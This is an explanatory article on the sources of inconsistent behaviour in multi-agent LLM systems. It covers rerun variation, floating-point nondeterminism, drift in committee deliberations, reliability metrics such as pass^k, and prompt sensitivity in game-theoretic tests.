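# Why multi-agent LLM systems behave inconsistently: sources of variation in collaborative and competitive tasks

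## Multi-agent systems and four kinds of inconsistency

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write, answer questions and produce computer code. An agent is an LLM run in a loop, repeatedly reading messages or observations and then writing messages or taking actions. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs affect one another or contribute to one result. Developers build such systems to divide long jobs, to let one agent check another's work, or to study bargaining and games. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that in October 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, added a trial feature that lets an agent write a program to run many other agents in phases and combine their results.

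A run is one complete execution of a system on one task. A multi-agent system can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Its behaviour can also change when someone rewords an instruction, swaps a model or adds an agent. All of these are called "inconsistent" behaviour, but they have different causes and remedies.

### From one agent to a team

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, put the construction of an agent into a short equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness is ordinary computer code. It assembles the prompt (the text that the model reads), sends it to the model, interprets the reply, runs whatever tool the reply calls for, such as a web search or a test script, and puts the tool's output into the next prompt. The model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so what an agent has to go on at step ten is whatever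 the harness has preserved from steps one to nine. For this reason a test of an agent is always a test of model and harness together, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes explicitly.

Suppose an online shop charges for shipping on orders of exactly €50, although orders of €50 or more should ship free. The bug report also requires that the fix not change the format of saved orders, because the accounting software reads them. One agent, the planner, reads the report and writes a brief. A second, the executor, opens the code, edits it, runs the tests and hands over the changed files with the test output. A third, the verifier, checks the files and test output against the report and approves or rejects the fix. All three may be the same language model with different prompts and separate histories.

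Suppose the planner leaves the sentence about saved orders out of its brief. The executor, which never receives the report, corrects the shipping fee and also tidies up the order format. The tests pass, so the outcome depends on whether the verifier notices the problem. On another run, the planner includes the sentence and the problem never arises.

A role, such as planner, executor or verifier, is the part a developer assigns to an agent through its prompt or its permissions. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that includes 650 adapted bug reports from open-source projects, enforces roles with operating-system permissions. The planner can read the full requirements but cannot edit anything. The executor can edit and run code but receives only a brief, and the verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence before giving a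 verdict. If only prompts set the roles, a verifier can rewrite the code itself, so an agent's role name may be a poor guide to what it did.

Teams also differ in structure, meaning which agents can message each other and whether one agent directs the rest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) distinguishes four structures. In an independent team, the agents work without contact, and a final step gathers their outputs. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, assigns it and combines the results; the other agents exchange messages only with the orchestrator. In a decentralized team, every agent can message every other, typically over several rounds of debate, and no agent is in charge. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets some of the other agents message each other directly.

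The bug-fixing trio passes work from one agent to the next and fits none of the four exactly. If the planner also received the test output and the verdict, and decided whether to try again, it would be an orchestrator and the team would be centralized. Two centralized teams with the same message routes can still differ in whether the orchestrator may overrule the other agents, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and what ends the work. The designer has to choose each of these separately.

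### Collaborative, competitive and mixed-motive tasks

What counts as good behaviour in a team depends on whose interests the agents serve. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of games for testing models that read both images and text, defines three types of task by their rewards. In a collaborative task, all agents receive the same reward as one another. Its examples include Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score. The bug-fixing team's task is also collaborative. In a competitive task, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss, as in Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker. In a mixed-motive task, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

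*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a mixed-motive example, a conquest game in which each player races to reach a secret objective first. Players can negotiate in private, but their deals aren't binding. Two players may benefit from leaving each other's borders alone for a while, and one may later gain more by attacking.

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the mixture of private and shared interests. Agent i's payoff is α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff shared by the whole group, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, only the shared payoff counts, and as α rises, the agent's private payoff counts for more. A language-model agent's interests come from the prompt or the scoring rule, so a designer can change them with a one-sentence edit.

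The strict definition of a collaborative task excludes some cases that look collaborative. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of two agents that want the same prize when only one can win it, which makes their interests opposed. Agents are most likely to have identical interests when one person or firm deploys them on a single job. Even these agents can fail together if they follow different conventions. For example, driving on the left or the right is safe only if every car on the road does the same.

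Whether variation is a fault also depends on the type of task. If the bug-fixing team repairs the shop on Monday and breaks it on Tuesday, something is wrong. But a poker player that always bets the same hands is easy to exploit. Good play requires what game theorists call a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability instead of fixing one choice. A good player's moves will therefore differ between runs, and its play should be judged by the average payoff.

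### Four meanings of "inconsistent"

Results can differ between identical reruns, between equivalent wordings, between configurations, and between tasks.

| Results differ between | What stays the same | Example with the bug-fixing team |
|---|---|---|
| Identical reruns | Task, prompts, models and settings | One run repairs the shipping fee; the next also breaks the order format |
| Equivalent wordings | Task, incentives, models and settings | The team succeeds with "fix the shipping fee" and fails with "correct the delivery charge" |
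| Configurations (roles, models, team size) | Task | A new model in the verifier role approves a change that the old one rejected |
| Tasks | The whole system | The team always repairs the shipping fee and never repairs a fault in the tax calculation |

Here, rerun variation means differences between identical reruns, and prompt sensitivity means a change in behaviour caused by rewording that leaves the task and incentives the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, the first as part of "consistency" and the second as part of "robustness". It also distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistent paths. A team may fix the bug on every run but take different steps each time, which matters little to the shop's customers but a good deal to an auditor.

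Some of the variation between reruns is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each time computing a probability for every token it could write next. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks among them. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, they have about 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5.

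Setting the temperature to zero only partly cures inconsistency. According to Anthropic's *Method*, the reference page for this setting in one of the company's software libraries, results are not fully deterministic even at zero. Some current models also restrict the setting. Anthropic notes that on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error.

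Eliminating variation between reruns would leave the other kinds in place. A model at temperature zero may answer two phrasings of the same question differently, and give the same two answers on every rerun. Testing twenty phrasings and finding no difference doesn't show a developer what a new model in the verifier role will do. Freezing the models, roles and prompts prevents variation caused by configuration changes, but it doesn't make the tax calculation any easier.

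Reducing one kind of inconsistency can make another worse. Suppose a team answers each yes-or-no question by taking the majority answer from three independent runs. If a single run gets one question right 80% of the time and another right 30% of the time, the majority vote raises accuracy on the first to about 90% and lowers it on the second to about 22%. The answers to both questions vary less between reruns, but the gap in accuracy between the questions grows from 50 percentage points to 68.

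The four kinds are also easy to confuse in measurements. If a team succeeds under one wording and fails under another, with a single run of each, rerun variation alone could explain the difference. The experimenter has to run each wording several times and check whether results differ more between wordings than between reruns of the same wording. Similarly, one agent may outscore another only because it happens to suit the tasks in the sample. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends splitting the variation in scores by source, which can reveal such an interaction between agent and task. All of this requires records, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a minimum that includes the model, prompts, tools, memory, verifier, error-recovery rules, versions and budget.

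### Measuring repeated success: pass@1 and pass^k

The most common score for an agent is pass@1, the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. When there are several runs, pass@1 is the mean of their success rates (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). It measures how often the system succeeds, but not whether it solves the same tasks each time.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a second measure for that purpose. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that a system solves the same task in all k attempts. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep the one that passes the tests. Pass^k is more useful to an airline, because each customer gets one conversation and the airline needs all of them to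 go well.

To estimate pass^k, run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, it is 28/45, or about 0.62. If a task has fewer than k successes, its estimate is zero. The simpler calculation, (8/10)² = 0.64, comes out too high on average, because it allows the same successful run to count twice. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress the order of the steps: compute the estimate for each task first, then average over tasks. Raising the overall average to the power k generally gives a different number.

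Two systems can have the same average success rate but very different values of pass^8, the probability of solving a task on all eight of eight runs. Suppose systems A and B both average 80% on 100 tasks. System A solves the same 80 tasks on every run and always fails the other 20, so its pass^8 is (80 × 1 + 20 × 0)/100 = 0.80. System B solves each task with probability 0.8, independently on each run, so its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 0.17.

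| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| pass@8 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The last row uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues, which computes (2p − 1)² from each task's success rate p and averages the results over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The two systems are the extreme cases for an average success rate of 80%. Any system with that average has a pass^8 between 0.17 and 0.80, depending on how unevenly its failures are spread across tasks.

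Retrying doesn't help A, so its owner has to improve it on the 20 hard tasks or stop giving it those tasks. But a retry is nearly always enough for B, provided there is a way to tell a good result from a bad one.

The same split determines how much a tester learns from extra runs. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of a benchmark average is (τ² + w/N)/M, for M tasks with N runs each. Here τ² is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of one task. System A has τ² = 0.16 and w = 0, while system B has τ² = 0 and w = 0.16. With one run per task, the systems look the same, and each has a standard error of 4 percentage points if the 100 tasks are a random sample of a larger population. Eight runs per task reduce B's standard error to about 1.4 points but leave A's at 4, which only more tasks would reduce.

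These calculations assume that the runs are separate attempts at the same task. The harness must therefore restore the starting state before each run. If the executor's edits from the first run are still in the shop's code, the second run starts with a different bug. The definition of an identical rerun is also partly a choice. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and can phrase the same request differently in two runs of the same task, so pass^k there reflects some sensitivity to wording as well as rerun variation.

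The figure of 0.17 also assumes that the runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs can share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache (stored results that later runs reuse). If a shared condition makes all eight runs succeed or fail together, pass^8 rises above 0.17 and pass@8 falls, even though the average stays at 80%.

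## Why repeated runs of the same team diverge

Two identical reruns of the bug-fixing team start from the same text and diverge at the first token that differs. After that, the model is continuing a different text in each run, and the differences can grow until one run repairs the shop and the other breaks it.

Suppose the planner has written "Fix the shipping fee for orders of exactly €50" and must now generate the next token. The model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A comma has a probability of 41%, and a full stop has 40%. The comma leads to "and keep the order format unchanged", which tells the executor about the saved orders. If the model picks the full stop instead, the executor may not get this information, and the order format is again at risk of being changed.

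The difference can also disappear before it affects the result. The planner may mention the format in its next sentence, the executor may leave the format alone anyway, or the verifier may catch the mistake. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 records of single agents, built on six models, using software tools to solve tasks. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the details of each call. Only the sequence of tools predicted success, so a word-by-word comparison of two runs makes them look more different than they are.

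Above temperature zero, the model draws tokens at random, so two runs can diverge even where one token is much more likely than the rest. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, and reports reruns on 624 patients, each with one agent removed. The removed agents start work only after the ranking is complete, so their absence cannot affect it. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first still moved by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, because the agent that does the ranking runs at temperature 0.3 and drew different tokens each time. In one comparison the outcome changed for 57 patients, though most of the gains and losses cancelled out in the average. A developer who didn't know the order of the steps could easily have attributed the change to the missing agent.

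### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Reruns on hosted services often differ even at temperature zero, because the scores used to choose each token can change slightly between runs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model computes each score from a very large number of such sums.

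Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that a model's calculations vary between runs because the server is handling a different set of requests, not because the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server's calculations give the same result every time. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the arithmetic in whatever way is fastest for that batch. It may split one long sum among several processors and then combine the partial results when there are few requests, but leave each sum to a single processor when there are many. The order of addition, and therefore the last digits of the scores, depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control.

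The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and later splits produced the other variations. The lab then switched to arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

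Rounding changes the output only when two candidates for the next word are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example. In one run, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". In another run of the same question, "know" led with 49.75% to 43.91% for "have".

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores must be for batching to change which one ranks first. For 32,640 token choices by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, they compared the scores when the model processed each text alone with the scores when it processed the text in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times, or about once in 500 choices. All 62 changes fell among the 1,405 choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. The top token never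 changed when the researchers reran each text alone.

Even a change once in 500 tokens adds up, because teams of agents write a lot of text. If every token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, 17% of 100-token messages and 61% of 500-token messages would contain at least one change. These figures are only illustrative, because near-ties cluster in passages where the model is uncertain, and the rate varies by model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier measurements of 0.3% to 1.3% on larger models.

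The effect doesn't grow steadily with batch size. In a one-prompt demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's output in a batch of 8 diverged at token 58 from its output when the prompt was run alone, while its output in batches of 32 and 128 matched. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a similar pattern with text length. On one chip, batching disturbed more than half of the score gaps at 256 tokens but none at 512, so testing only at 512 would make the system look deterministic.

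The number format matters much more. Most services store numbers in 16 bits to save memory and time, often in the BF16 format, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. One model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, over 90% of its responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

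The standard deviation of 9.15 points is partly due to the small size of the test, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, even though nearly all of its responses had diverged. Also, a run on different chips isn't strictly an identical rerun. But customers of a hosted service usually can't tell which machine answered, so they will experience the change as rerun variation.

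People who run their own models can use several fixes. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Batch-invariant routines are also slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's early version, 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Setting a fixed random seed, a number that makes random draws repeatable, is not enough. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the draw, but batching can still change the scores.

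Repeated runs at temperature zero can still give similar results. *MemCode* (2026), a memory system for agents, answered the same 1,540 questions about long conversations in six runs, using GPT-4o-mini through a hosted service at temperature zero. Total accuracy differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions, between the best and worst runs.

### How far single agents drift apart

An agent has more chances to diverge on a long task, because each action changes what it sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, from February 2026, measured this divergence on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source software, where automated tests check each fix. The study covered three models with downloadable weights, two harnesses and two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Every run used a single agent,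 so the results describe the variation each agent brings to a team before agents exchange any messages.

Within each combination, pass@1 differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Model and harness | At the usual temperature | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
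| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any row. The standard deviation rose in four rows, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it, and none of the increases is large enough to rule out chance. The loss of accuracy is much clearer for DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, whose solve rate was 11 to 15 percentage points lower at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature to make an agent more consistent may therefore reduce its accuracy without improving its consistency.

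Even with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, an average over 500 tasks hides a good deal of variation on individual tasks. In five attempts at its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on 37.4% of tasks. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the strongest combination, that share was 27.1%.

The runs split early, typically within the first 1% of their length. With nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 for DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature and 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. Temperature zero delayed the split by only a few dozen tokens in runs thousands of tokens long.

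A small difference in wording can lead two runs to different outcomes. In one task, Qwen3-32B was asked to add a way to loop directly over the Paginator in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The Paginator divides long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run had the right file, but it inserted its code in a place that broke the program's syntax, and it failed. The second run examined the surrounding code more closely, found the correct place and succeeded.

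This pair of runs doesn't establish that the difference at token 94 decided the outcome. The server could also have changed any later token, so two runs that agreed at token 94 might have split at token 200 and ended just as differently. To attribute an outcome to one early difference, an experimenter has to hold all later sources of variation fixed.

Newer models still vary between identical runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested coding agents in September 2026 by asking them to improve a working program that predicts late flights. It combined three harnesses with two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each combination 52 times. The score was the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the original program scored 0.7148. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107,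 larger than the 0.0095 spread between the averages of the six combinations. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from what the agents had written. Each run again used a single agent rather than a team.

### How committees enlarge small differences

When agents read each other's messages, one changed token can affect several agents at once. In experiments from March 2026, committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then recommended one of three options. The 12 questions covered subjects such as immigration, health and climate. In each round, every agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and the last 15 arguments (three full rounds). It replied with an argument and a numerical rating of its support for each option.

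To eliminate rerun variation, the experimenters ran all five agents on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, at temperature zero on a single chip, one process at a time. Entire 20-round discussions then repeated exactly. Next they reworded the scenario in 20 ways that kept its meaning, and changed nothing else. The discussions diverged over the rounds and often ended in different recommendations. Each wording gave the same result every time, so this is prompt sensitivity. But it is also relevant to reruns, because it shows that a small difference can grow during a discussion even without randomness.

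A second group of experiments used commercial interfaces, again at temperature zero. Most of these committees ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated runs still drifted apart, even though the wording stayed the same. Most likely, the providers' servers introduced small initial differences and the discussion enlarged them, although an outside user can't observe the servers directly.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) points to agents' names as another source of initial differences. Its simulated conversations also varied between runs at temperature zero, and each run gave the agents different names. The names were part of the text the agents read, so they could change the discussion. Within a single run, though, the agents tended to converge on the same ideas.

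To measure the drift in the policy committees, the experimenters averaged the five agents' preferences in each round. For run r, this gives a list of three numbers, x_r(t), for round t. They then calculated

D(t) = the average of ‖x_r(t) − x_s(t)‖ over all pairs of runs r and s,

where the bars denote the distance between the two lists. If D(t) grows by a constant percentage per round, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The experimenters fitted such a line to rounds 3 to 20 and took its slope, λ. Over n rounds, D(t) then grows by a factor of e^(λn), where e is about 2.718. A positive slope means that runs are moving apart, and a negative one means that they are coming back together.

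The slopes below come from a health-policy question, with 19 or 20 runs of each type of committee through commercial interfaces.

| Committee | Slope λ | Growth over 17 rounds | Rounds needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | about 1.5 times | 31 |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | about 2.5 times | 13 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | about 5 times | 7 |

Suppose a committee gives option A a weight of 0.50 and option B 0.30 in round 3. In another run, 0.026 of that weight has moved from A to B. If the first run's weights stay the same and the difference between the runs grows fivefold by round 20, the second run then gives A 0.37 and B 0.43, and the recommendation changes. If the difference grows by a factor of only 1.5 or 2.5, A still wins. Whether drift changes the recommendation therefore depends on how close the options were to begin with and how fast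 the runs diverge.

The slope resembles the Lyapunov exponent, which mathematicians use to identify chaos, the exponential growth of arbitrarily small differences in a system that follows fixed rules. The committee results don't prove chaos in this sense, because a Lyapunov exponent describes infinitely small differences over unlimited time, while these runs differed by whole tokens or phrases and lasted 20 rounds. A line fitted to 18 points also can't establish that the runs separated exponentially, though it can show that they separated.

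Assigning roles to a committee of identical models increased the drift, as did mixing models without roles. However, the committee with both mixed models and roles drifted less than the one with mixed models alone. The mixed committee combined GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so it differed from the uniform committee in the particular models used as well as in their variety. One unstable member may account for some of its greater drift.

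Removing the chair's special instructions reduced the slope more than removing those of any other role. The estimated slope fell on all five questions tested, but the reduction was clear on only two, immigration and health. One possible explanation is that the chair's messages influence everyone else's, so a change in one of them affects an unusually large part of the discussion.

Shortening the agents' memory reduced the drift. When each agent saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the slope fell in all four questions tested. When each saw only the last argument, the slope was also lower than with 15 in both questions tested. This fits the idea that old differences keep returning through the transcript, and it gives designers a simple remedy. However, an agent may lose an argument it needs, and a committee can be stable because it has forgotten the best objection. The experiments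 measured only how stable the recommendations were, not how good they were.

### Near-tie tokens as branch points

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) followed up the committee experiments in November 2026 with *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They asked whether the points where a discussion can split are the near-ties that matter for batching, and what happens to the decision after a split. As before, five agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct discussed health financing for 20 rounds at temperature zero.

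They first confirmed that a recorded discussion repeated token for token. Then they chose positions among the first ten tokens of five messages. Some were near-ties, where the top two scores were close, and others were clear-cut. At each position they disturbed the calculation inside the model. A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a long list of numbers, h. In a late layer, the researchers replaced h with

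h + ε‖h‖v,

where v is a direction of length one, ‖h‖ is the size of the list, and ε sets the strength of the disturbance, from 0 to 1. The model then continued normally. A test counted as a branch if any of the next ten tokens differed from the recording.

Near-tie positions branched in 604 of 5,120 tests (11.8%), while clear-cut positions branched in none of 2,560. One test in eight used a disturbance of zero as a check, and none of those branched. The strongest disturbances were as large as the model's own internal signal, far beyond any rounding error, but the contrast also held at strengths of 0.1 or less, where near-ties branched in 142 of 3,840 tests and clear-cut positions in none of 1,920.

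Branching also depended on the direction of the disturbance to the internal signal. When the disturbance narrowed the gap between the top two scores, 43.3% of tests branched, compared with 2.5% for an equally strong disturbance in the opposite direction. This is strong evidence that the narrow gap itself makes these positions fragile, rather than some other property they share.

The clear-cut tokens might have been mostly punctuation, which would be hard to change anyway, so Shimao and Khern-am-nuai repeated the test on tokens made of letters or digits. They found 136 branches in 1,260 near-tie tests and again none in 1,260 clear-cut ones. The pattern also held on five other policy questions, with 542 branches in 3,640 near-tie tests and 3 in 1,820 clear-cut ones, and on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

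To test how a branch affects the committee, the researchers put the altered message into the transcript and let the discussion run to the end. All 15 branches at near-ties left a lasting difference in the text. Four changed the committee's recorded preferences or its decision, including three that changed the final decision. In the other 11, the agents used different words but reached the same result. When the researchers restarted 16 discussions without altering anything, every later message and the final decision matched the recording. So, unlike in the Django case, nothing else varied after the branch that could explain the three changed decisions.

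Three in 15 can't be used to estimate how often committees' decisions change in practice, because the researchers selected branches that had already occurred and used artificial disturbances that were not designed to match the size or frequency of real batching effects. The thousands of tests also came from five messages in one discussion, so they provide less independent information than their number suggests. The model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may have fewer near-ties or be better at correcting another agent's odd remark.

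The follow-up also has no matched single-agent control. A lone agent writing an equally long text also rereads its own words at every step, so a changed token could redirect it in the same way. To measure how much the other agents add, an experimenter would have to make the same change in a lone agent, in a committee with a shared transcript and in a committee whose members can't read each other's messages, and compare the outcomes. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai propose this comparison as a next step.

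## How the wording of instructions changes behaviour

Rewording an instruction sometimes reverses an agent's behaviour and sometimes barely affects it. In one experiment, the cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents fell by 76 percentage points when researchers changed the layout of a short character description. In another, varying the prompts across 625 combinations made little difference to how well two models played a word game. The contrast comes partly from how the researchers designed their tests and probably also from the tasks.

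### How to test prompt sensitivity

A fair test of wording changes the words and keeps the facts, the options and the payoffs fixed. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) divides a prompt into x, which is everything that affects how good each choice is, and z, which is everything else. In a game about dividing money, the sum at stake and the result of refusing an offer are part of x. The other player's name, such as "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or "Player A", is part of z because it doesn't affect the payoffs. If there is a single best way to act for each x, an agent that acts well will behave the same way under every z.

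Rewording an instruction can easily change its meaning by accident. "Correct the delivery charge" gives the bug-fixing team the same job as "fix the shipping fee", but "quickly fix the shipping fee" also makes speed a priority. If the team then skips a test, it may be following the new instruction.

The difference between wordings also has to exceed rerun variation. Suppose agents cooperate in 30 of 50 runs with one wording (60%) and in 22 of 50 with another (44%). The standard error of the difference is

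√(0.60 × 0.40/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. Even if the wording had no effect, chance would produce a gap of 16 points or more about one time in ten. With 300 runs of each wording, the standard error falls to 4 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation. The calculation has to count whole runs, because the rounds within one game influence each other.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) applies this method to games in which players talk and vote to expose hidden opponents. The experimenters saved 30 games at the start of each day of play, then replayed them with one player's speech rewritten. They also ran each replay twice without rewriting to measure how much the results varied between runs. To reduce noise, they stored the model's replies up to the first rewritten speech and reused them in every version.

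### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Many tests of wording use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this version, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

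Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore always better for you, and the same is true for the other player, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, when cooperating would have given them 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation has the highest joint welfare, which is the sum of the two payoffs.

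Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, used these payoffs in ten-round games. They gave each agent a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The character was strategic and aimed to maximise its payoff. They wrote the persona as plain prose, a descriptive bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times.

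GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often when given the bullet list than when given the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the layout had almost no effect.

The effect also appears against an opponent programmed always to cooperate, so it doesn't depend on two agents provoking each other. Against this opponent, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 more points per round than those with the prose. Since a player facing it gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating, the agents with the table must have defected in practically every round and those with the prose in practically none. Both groups had the same stated aim, but only the agents with the table pursued it successfully.

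Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, while reformatting the record of past rounds mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

### Showing payoffs, reordering options and removing the story

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested wording on a much wider set of situations in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a benchmark of 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, each built on one of six simple games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. The basic version describes the outcomes in words, and another version adds a numerical payoff for each. In the main tests, each model played against itself.

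Averaged over 14 models, adding the numbers raised the rate of equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. The rate of choices that maximise joint welfare fell by 10.6 points. When the researchers reran 13 models five times on 278 scenarios, the standard deviation of the overall welfare rate was 1.6 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the average shift.

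The average combines very different results from different models. The welfare rate fell by 15 to 30 points in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It hardly changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose in Grok 4.1 Fast.

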